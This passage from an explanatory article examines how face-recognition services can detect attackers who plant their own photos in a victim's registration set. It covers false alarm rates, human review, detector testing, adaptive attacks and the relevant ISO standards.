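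Good extractors can handle much more than the envelope suggests. In a 2026 demonstration, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Given a full-profile picture of him from 2014, algorithms ranked the portrait first, although they failed on a few other pictures of him. The demonstration used only one man's face, but it suggests an operator can often reduce false alarms by replacing an old extractor.

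An age gap between photos matters most when the older photo shows a teenager. In searches of border photos from 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photo was ten years old and showed them in their early teens. Recognition was most accurate for people between 30 and 60. These rates come from searches of a large gallery and don't carry over directly to comparing two photos, but they suggest that among people with old passports, a 23-year-old is more likely than a 45-year-old to fail a comparison with a trusted reference.

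An attacker could also plant a poor picture of himself to make the difference between the photos harder to detect. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel picture that receives a high similarity score against a different person's face, and both false matches and false non-matches become more common as the head turns. The service should therefore reject tiny or badly angled pictures before it compares the photos.

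Extractors also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on photography. They are more common when the camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, or when nobody adjusts it for a very tall or short person. The groups affected can change with the photos. Explore AI Ethics (2019) reports that in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), Asian and American Indian people had higher false non-match rates in US police photos. In the test's lower-quality border photos, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people.

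Comparing many pairs can turn a modest difference in failure rates between groups into a large one. If 0.2% of genuine pairs fail in one group and 0.6% in another, and failures are independent, the rule that flags any failed pair stops 8.6% of genuine users in the first group and 24% in the second. A service can reduce such differences by asking users to face a window or raise the phone, and by making sure the software sets the exposure for the face rather than the background.

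False matches have the opposite effect on a consistency check, letting a planted photo pass. NIST explains that false match rates differ between groups even with excellent photos, partly because some groups are under-represented in the algorithm's training data. In Grother's presentation, one algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, and one in 1,550 pairs of men the same age born in Ghana, at the same threshold. Someone from a group with many false matches therefore has less protection against an attacker from the same group. Raising the threshold for everyone would improve that protection but also stop more genuine users. Grother recommends that operators look for such differences in daily use and ask the developer to fix them, or choose another algorithm.

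### Varied photos or a strict check

Varied registration photos make later logins easier but require a looser consistency check. Strict limits on pose and lighting also mean that some people will need several tries to take acceptable photos.

Variety among a user's photos weakens the check a lot against morphs and close relatives, but only a little against ordinary planted photos. Suppose all of a user's photos come from one session and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another. A morph halfway between the user and a stranger then scores about 0.57 against the other photos, and a threshold of 0.65 catches it. If the user adds a photo in new glasses that scores only 0.4 against the rest, the operator has to lower the threshold below 0.4 to accept it, and the morph passes too. A plain photo of an unrelated attacker still scores close to 0 and is easy to catch.

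A service can get some of both benefits by taking the photos in two stages. It first takes a few similar frontal photos and compares them at a strict threshold. It then asks the user to turn their head or put on glasses while the camera keeps running, and compares each new photo with the first ones at a lower threshold. Continuous video makes it harder for another person to step in unnoticed, although an attacker who injects video could still show anything. The lower threshold is risky if the system uses the closest-match rule.

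### What to do after an alarm

The choice of response affects genuine users as much as the choice of threshold.

| Response | Burden on a genuine user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retake the photos | Usually a minute or two | An attacker who still controls the route can plant photos again |
| Drop the outlier | None at first, perhaps more failed logins later | It may delete the owner's photo and keep the attacker's |
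| Ask for a second proof of identity | Several minutes, and a suitable document | Some genuine users have no such document |
| Notify the user by another channel | Reading a message | The user may ignore it, or the attacker may control the address |
| Send the photos to a person | A wait of hours or days | Reviewers make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces |

Retaking the photos is the natural first response. In 2019, NIST quoted Grother as saying something similar about login, that a second attempt usually works for someone who can't get into their phone. If one in ten of the 11,100 wrongly flagged users failed again, about 1,100 would still need help. The share could be much lower if the cause was a passing shadow, or higher if the user's only camera is poor. The app should therefore explain what went wrong, not just ask for another try.

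The service should limit the number of retakes. If the detector catches 95% of poisoned sets and each try is independent, an attacker with three tries gets past it about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single try. The retake should also use a different route if possible, because malware that replaced photos on the user's laptop may have no access to their phone. If the attacker gives up and lets the owner's new photos through, the account is safe, but the service may never learn of the attack.

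Dropping the outlier is the most convenient response but also the riskiest. It is reasonable only if a trusted reference shows which photos to keep, and even then the service should record the alarm.

The service can ask people who fail the retake for a second proof of identity, which is stronger evidence than new photos because the attacker has to defeat another check. It should accept more than one kind of proof, such as a passport chip, a branch visit or a code sent to an address it has already verified. Otherwise, false alarms mostly burden people without a passport.

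A service can easily send a message after every registration, flagged or not. But if an attacker opens a new account in a victim's name, the message won't reach the victim, because the service has only the contact details the attacker supplied.

### Can a reviewer spot the wrong face?

Cole and colleagues expect a human reviewer to judge DEFEAT's alarms easily, because photos that fool the software are "hard to escape from human eyes". They want a detector to select the suspicious photos because people couldn't practically screen every one. Their expectation is probably right for many random attackers, since anyone would notice a young man among photos of an old woman. It is much less reliable when the attacker and owner are of the same sex and similar age.

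The task may look easier than it is because people recognise familiar faces very well, even in bad photos, whereas a reviewer at a web service has normally never seen the customer before. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office under favourable conditions. Officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on the screen showed the student standing at their desk. The genuine photos were a few days old. For the false ones, the researchers chose the most similar face from a diverse group of about 17 students of the same sex, so close look-alikes were unlikely.

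The officers accepted 14% of the false photos and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Officers with many years in the job did no better than recent recruits. In a later test with pairs of photos shown side by side, some taken years apart, officers and untrained students had similar overall accuracy. When both photos showed the same person, participants recognised this only 71% of the time. Reviewers may therefore struggle to identify false alarms, because a detector is likely to flag genuine users whose photos are from different years.

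Reviewing is also harder because attacks are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only one in ten was. Real attacks are even rarer among the alarms in the example with a million registrations, at fewer than one in a hundred.

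Reviewing all of the roughly 11,200 alarms in that example, at two minutes each, would take about 370 hours. If the reviewers performed like the passport officers in the live test, they would reject about 670 genuine users and let 13 of the 95 attackers through. If they missed half the attackers because real cases are so rare, 47 or 48 would get through. Reviewers who see ten photos should do better than officers who saw only one, especially if the software sorts the photos into two groups. But nobody appears to have measured how well people find planted photos in a registration set.

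### Working with a similarity score

Showing reviewers the software's result helps, but less than you might expect. Mueller and colleagues gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatched. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with help from a system that was right on every pair. The researchers told them it had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests. No participant matched its perfect score, so they must have overruled some of its correct answers.

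Participants were equally accurate on average whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its verdict. With only the verdict, however, they were more inclined to say that two faces matched and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A service should therefore show its reviewers the score.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found a similar pattern when the system made mistakes. Among 101 people from earlier experiments, average accuracy rose from 76% to 85% with help from a simulated system that was right 98% of the time. People rejected some of its correct answers and missed some of its errors. In a new experiment with 160 participants, those who trusted automation more gained more from a system that was 95% accurate, but the average participant still did worse than the system alone. A few people reached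 100% with its help.

Reviewers can also rely too heavily on the software. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, people judged two faces as more alike when an algorithm had declared them a match. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. As its title indicates, people rely on the algorithm more when they are in a hurry. Reviewers with a long queue may confirm every alarm or, after hundreds of false alarms, start to dismiss them all.

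One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score, then combine the two. Carragher and colleagues cite research showing that combining independent judgements by people and algorithms can be much more accurate than using either alone. The service can also mix in test cases with known answers, which makes mismatches more frequent and lets reviewers learn from their mistakes. White and colleagues note that passport officers rarely find out whether they were right, and that training with feedback brings modest improvements.

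Choosing people who are good at matching faces would probably help more. On a face-matching test, some passport officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% (guessing would give 50%). A service can give applicants a similar test and select those who do best, instead of assuming that experience is enough.

Reviewers can still notice things a similarity score doesn't capture, for example that one photo shows a poster or that the software has cropped a friend's face. Grother thinks people may also do better than algorithms at ruling out a match from a small feature such as a mole, and at telling twins or siblings apart, if the images are good enough.

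For an existing account, the best person to ask may be the owner, who can recognise their own face far more reliably than a stranger can. After checking a second proof of identity, the service could use a session on another device to show the owner the photos it received and ask whether any of them shows someone else. This takes a genuine user a few seconds. The service shouldn't send the photos by ordinary email, because anyone who could read the mailbox would have them.

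## Testing a detector before relying on it

To choose a threshold, an operator needs measured detection and false alarm rates. The published tests of planted-photo detectors are small and partly flawed, so the operator will usually have to run a new test or ask the supplier for one.

### Whom to test on, and what to count

Nobody in the test should have appeared in the detector's training data, whether as a victim, an attacker or an ordinary user. DEFEAT's test broke this rule, so the network may have memorized the people. The same rule applies to the extractor's training data, because an extractor usually separates people it was trained on better than people it wasn't. The tester should therefore divide the people into groups before building any registration sets, and keep one group just for setting the threshold, because choosing the threshold on the test group makes a detector look better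 than it is.

The test should count registration sets, because a service accepts or stops a whole registration. Cole and colleagues counted individual photos, five per person. Photos of one person tend to pass or fail together, so 250 photos of 50 people are much weaker evidence than registration sets from 250 people.

Tests should vary the number of planted photos from one to all. Cole and colleagues stopped at five out of ten because more would lower the system's overall accuracy and alert the provider. But one photo is enough for the attacker under the closest-match rule, and six or more give the attacker a majority. The tester should report the results for each number separately, since an average could hide a complete failure at one or ten.

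Random strangers are the easiest attackers to detect, so the test also needs look-alikes. A larger pool of strangers contains more people who resemble somebody in the gallery of registered faces. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* describes an experiment with a gallery of 202 people in which accuracy fell as the researchers added between 1,000 and 10,000 strangers. For each victim, the tester should therefore use the extractor to find the most similar attacker in the largest pool available. The tester will probably have to recruit relatives. ISO/IEC's *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025) lists similarity between blood relatives as a separate vulnerability.

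Genuine sets should include photos taken years apart, with and without glasses, and with several cameras. Otherwise the test will underestimate false alarms. The test can also overestimate detection if every genuine set comes from one camera and every poisoned set from two, because a detector can then score well just by responding to the change of camera. Some poisoned sets should therefore contain photos of both people taken with the same camera.

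*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, so that readers can compare detectors. It also recommends testing on several datasets. Two detectors of altered images caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits, but on small colour photographs they had to flag 40% of genuine pictures to catch 70% of altered ones. A planted-photo detector likewise needs testing with cameras and extractors that its developers didn't use.

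Finally, the tester should check whether an attacker whose photo the detector missed can log in, because a missed photo does much less harm if it doesn't let anyone in. The check should cover both closest-match and averaged templates. *VTF900* (2026), a benchmark for matching thermal images with ordinary photos, still uses both.

### How many people a test needs

A third of LFW's 158 selected users is about 52 people. If a detector raises no false alarm on 52 genuine registration sets, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 6%. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a presentation from NIST, gives the formula for the highest rate compatible with no errors in $N$ independent trials, at 95% confidence:

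$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N} .$$

With no false alarms among 52 people, the exact upper limit is 5.6%. A service with 100,000 honest registrations might therefore stop anywhere from none to 5,600 of them. One false alarm among the 52 would raise the upper limit to almost 9%. The same formula applies to missed attacks, so a detector that catches all 52 independent attacks in a test could still miss more than one in 20 in use.

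Showing that an error rate is low takes fewer people than measuring it. To have a 90% chance of measuring the rate to within 30% of its true value, a tester needs enough people to produce about 30 errors.

| False alarm rate | Genuine sets needed, if none is flagged, to show the rate is no higher | Genuine sets needed to measure the rate to within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
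| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Both calculations assume independent trials, and Iyer warns that the second is not mathematically justified when a test reuses the same people. Pairing each of 52 victims with each of 52 attackers gives 2,704 poisoned sets from only 104 people. Such combinations help find weaknesses, but the tester should calculate the uncertainty from the number of people.

A plain similarity rule needs no training group, so if its threshold comes from other data, all 158 LFW users can go into the test. A result without false alarms would then put an upper limit of 1.9% on the false-alarm rate. *VTF900* would lower that limit to 0.33% because it has 900 people, with an average of 115 ordinary images each, including frontal and profile views. VGGFace2 is larger still, with over 9,000 people, but Cole and colleagues' extractor was trained on it, so it wouldn't give a fair test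 of that extractor.

The best source of genuine sets is the service itself, where the operator can first run the detector in the background, as Ngan suggests for morph detectors. Attacks are so rare that a few undiscovered ones would hardly change the measured false alarm rate. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for biometric enrolment* (2025) similarly suggests piloting a registration service with a representative sample of its users before fully launching it.

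### An attacker who knows the detector

The attacker in the test so far ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and chooses images meant to pass it. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), developers must fully specify a defence before testing it against an adaptive attacker, and must run a new test if they change the defence.

Cole and colleagues expect DEFEAT to work even if the attacker knows its design, but they didn't test this. They argue that the attacker's photos would have to fool both FaceNet and the detector's network while keeping the distances between photos normal, which they call "very challenging if not impossible".

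Tests of detectors for altered images provide strong evidence that an attacker can fool two neural networks at once. Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors, and the three that used a second network were the least effective. One of the three had 98% accuracy against attackers who ignored it. But when Carlini and Wagner searched for alterations that fooled both networks together, they succeeded every time, and the alterations had to be only about 10% larger. The second network adds little difficulty because an attacker can treat two networks in sequence as one longer network.

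Carlini and Wagner's test of another detector shows why one failed attack proves little. The detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. Their first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. After they changed their method, 98% got through. They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors that wasn't completely broken, because on colour photographs the alterations had to be five times as large, although people still couldn't see them.

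DEFEAT's attacker has a harder task in some ways than Carlini and Wagner had. They could change every pixel, but someone who has to stand in front of a camera can't. The planted photos also have to make the system accept the attacker's unaltered face later. So Cole and colleagues may be right about some attackers, but the second network is a poor reason to think so.

Developers have since begun to run adaptive tests themselves, but these tests have often missed attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 of the published defences against altered images that they studied, although almost all had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Many developers had reused an attack designed for some other defence, and complicated defences often depended on only one or two parts. The developers of all but one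 defence replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests hadn't shown the defences worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) later explained why convincing detectors are so rare. It proved that anyone with a detector that withstands alterations up to a certain size can build a classifier that withstands alterations half as large. If the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches for a similar image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the proof offers a way to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, which makes the claims implausible. However, the proof concerns small changes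 to single images and doesn't apply to a set of plain photos of two people.

### Filters for poisoned data

Research on filters for training data is closer to the problem of planted photos, because in both cases the attacker adds examples to a collection and the defender tries to remove them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that discard unusual examples, such as those far from the average of their class or from their nearest neighbours. Existing attacks failed against these filters. Attacks designed to evade them raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, even though the attacker added only three examples for every 100 clean ones.

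The method included placing the poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to a filter that searches for isolated points. Planted photos of one attacker are naturally close together.

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker considerable advantages, letting him see all the clean training data and the test data and attack simple linear classifiers. He aimed to cause errors in general rather than to get one face accepted. Their filters were relative, discarding the most unusual 5% of each class, while the lowest-pair rule uses a fixed limit. The rule also compares every planted photo with every genuine one, so the attacker has to make the planted photos close to the owner's photos as well as to each other.

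### Choosing among ordinary photos

Everyone looks different from one photo to the next, so the simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to plant the unedited photos of himself that most resemble the owner. A detector of altered images will not flag them, because they have not been altered.

This probably gains the attacker little against a fixed similarity threshold if he and the owner are unrelated. Based on Dai and colleagues' measurements, the best of 100 photos would typically score only about 0.11 against a given photo of the owner, even in the unlikely case that the attacker's photos varied as much as photos of different strangers. To pass the lowest-pair rule at a threshold of 0.2, that photo would have to score nearly twice as high against every one of the owner's photos.

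Choosing the victim helps an attacker much more. At a false match rate of one in a million, an attacker who could choose among a million accounts would on average find one that his photo already matches. This is another reason to draw a test's look-alikes from a very large pool.

A trained detector may be more vulnerable to an attacker who chooses which photo to plant. Suppose it catches 95% of randomly chosen planted photos and the attacker has 20 to choose from. If the detector's mistakes were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 would pass. Its mistakes on photos of the same person aren't independent, so the chance should be lower, and the attacker can benefit only if he knows which photo will pass.

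A tester can measure how often a detector misses planted photos without simulating a real break-in. For each victim and attacker, software tries different selections of the attacker's photos and counts a miss if any selection gets past the detector. With 20 photos available and three to plant, there are only 1,140 selections. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the same kind of worst-case count for altered images. If one attack succeeds on 10% of images and another succeeds on a different 10%, the defence has failed on 20%.

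### What a similarity threshold still guarantees

Suppose the service rejects any registration set in which two photos have a similarity below $t$. Any planted photo that gets through must then have a similarity of at least $t$, as measured with the extractor, to each of the owner's photos, no matter how much the attacker knows about the check.

Under the closest-match rule, this limits what the attacker can gain with ordinary photos. If $t$ is at least as high as the match threshold, any photo he plants would already have let him in when compared with the owner's clean template. He still gains something, because his other photos will resemble the planted one, so he can get in reliably instead of relying on an occasional lucky match.

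If the consistency check is more lenient than the login, some look-alikes can gain access by planting a photo. For example, with $t = 0.2$ and a match threshold of 0.35, someone whose photos have a similarity of 0.25 to the owner's can't log in at first, but can after planting just one photo.

The argument also covers averaged templates. Let $o_1, \dots, o_n$ be the embeddings of the owner's photos, $\bar{o}$ their average and $a$ the embedding of a planted photo that passed the check. Then, for a positive $t$,

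$$\cos(a, \bar{o}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i a \cdot o_i}{\lVert \bar{o} \rVert} \ge \frac{t}{\lVert \bar{o} \rVert} \ge t ,$$

because an average of arrows of length one can't be longer than one. In the example where photos of one person have a similarity of 0.6, the average of ten has a length of 0.8. A check at 0.28 is therefore strict enough for a match threshold of 0.35, since anyone who passes it would score at least 0.35 against a clean template.

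The table shows how a fresh photo of the attacker scores against the average of ten photos.

| Similarity between the attacker's and owner's photos | None planted | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

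A check at 0.2 stops the attackers in the top two rows. An attacker at 0.2 just passes it and needs two planted photos to log in, while one at 0.3 can log in without planting any. The check therefore misses attackers between 0.2 and 0.28, who can log in only by planting photos. Raising the threshold to 0.28 stops them too, but it also stops more honest users whose photos vary.

The guarantee is much weaker for morphs and altered images, because it applies to the planted picture, not the attacker's everyday face. In the ideal geometry, an image with a similarity of $t$ to the owner can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ to a complete stranger. To keep that below a match threshold of 0.35, the check would need a minimum similarity of 0.94 to the owner, which hardly any honest user's photos would reach. Averaging helps a little, as a check at 0.5 then raises the number of such images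 the attacker needs from three to four out of ten.

The guarantee also needs a sound extractor and at least one genuine photo in the set.

A trained detector offers no comparable guarantee, because nobody can calculate in advance which images its network will accept. An operator who uses one should also keep the similarity threshold and stop a registration if either check fails. The detector can then catch more attackers but can't let through anyone the threshold would have stopped. The tester has to measure the false alarm rate of the two checks together.

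### No standard test yet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public benchmark or published standard for detecting registration sets that mix two people's ordinary photos. Recent papers usually use "poisoning" for something other than planting photos in registration data. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, define it as tampering with a model's training data. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes an attack on the data used to train a liveness check.

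Several standards cover neighbouring problems:

| Standard | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19792 | Published June 2025 | Security evaluation in general, including weak controls at registration |
| ISO/IEC 20059 | Published August 2025 | Resistance to morphs and other images that match several people |
| ISO/IEC TS 29196 | Published December 2025 | Good practice at registration, mainly with staff present |
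| ISO/IEC 25456 | In development | Detection of injected images and video |
| ISO/IEC 26655 | In development | Tests of deepfake detection |

The closest published test method is ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), but it covers morphs, and an ordinary photo of the attacker isn't one. The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25456, which builds on CEN's European specification, includes a separate evaluation of injection attacks at registration. A planted photo would count as an attack in that evaluation if someone injected it in place of the captured one. But the evaluation measures whether the system detects the injection, so it wouldn't cover the man in the BioID test, who registered his own live face. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* concerns deepfakes, not plain photos.

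The general rules for biometric tests still apply. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* covers the selection of test subjects, sample sizes, bias and uncertainty.

A benchmark for planted photos would be fairly easy to make from an existing face collection. Its makers would only have to publish a list of the images in each registration set, using different people's photos for training, threshold setting and testing. Developers would also need to publish their code so that others could attack their detectors. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers hadn't released the code.
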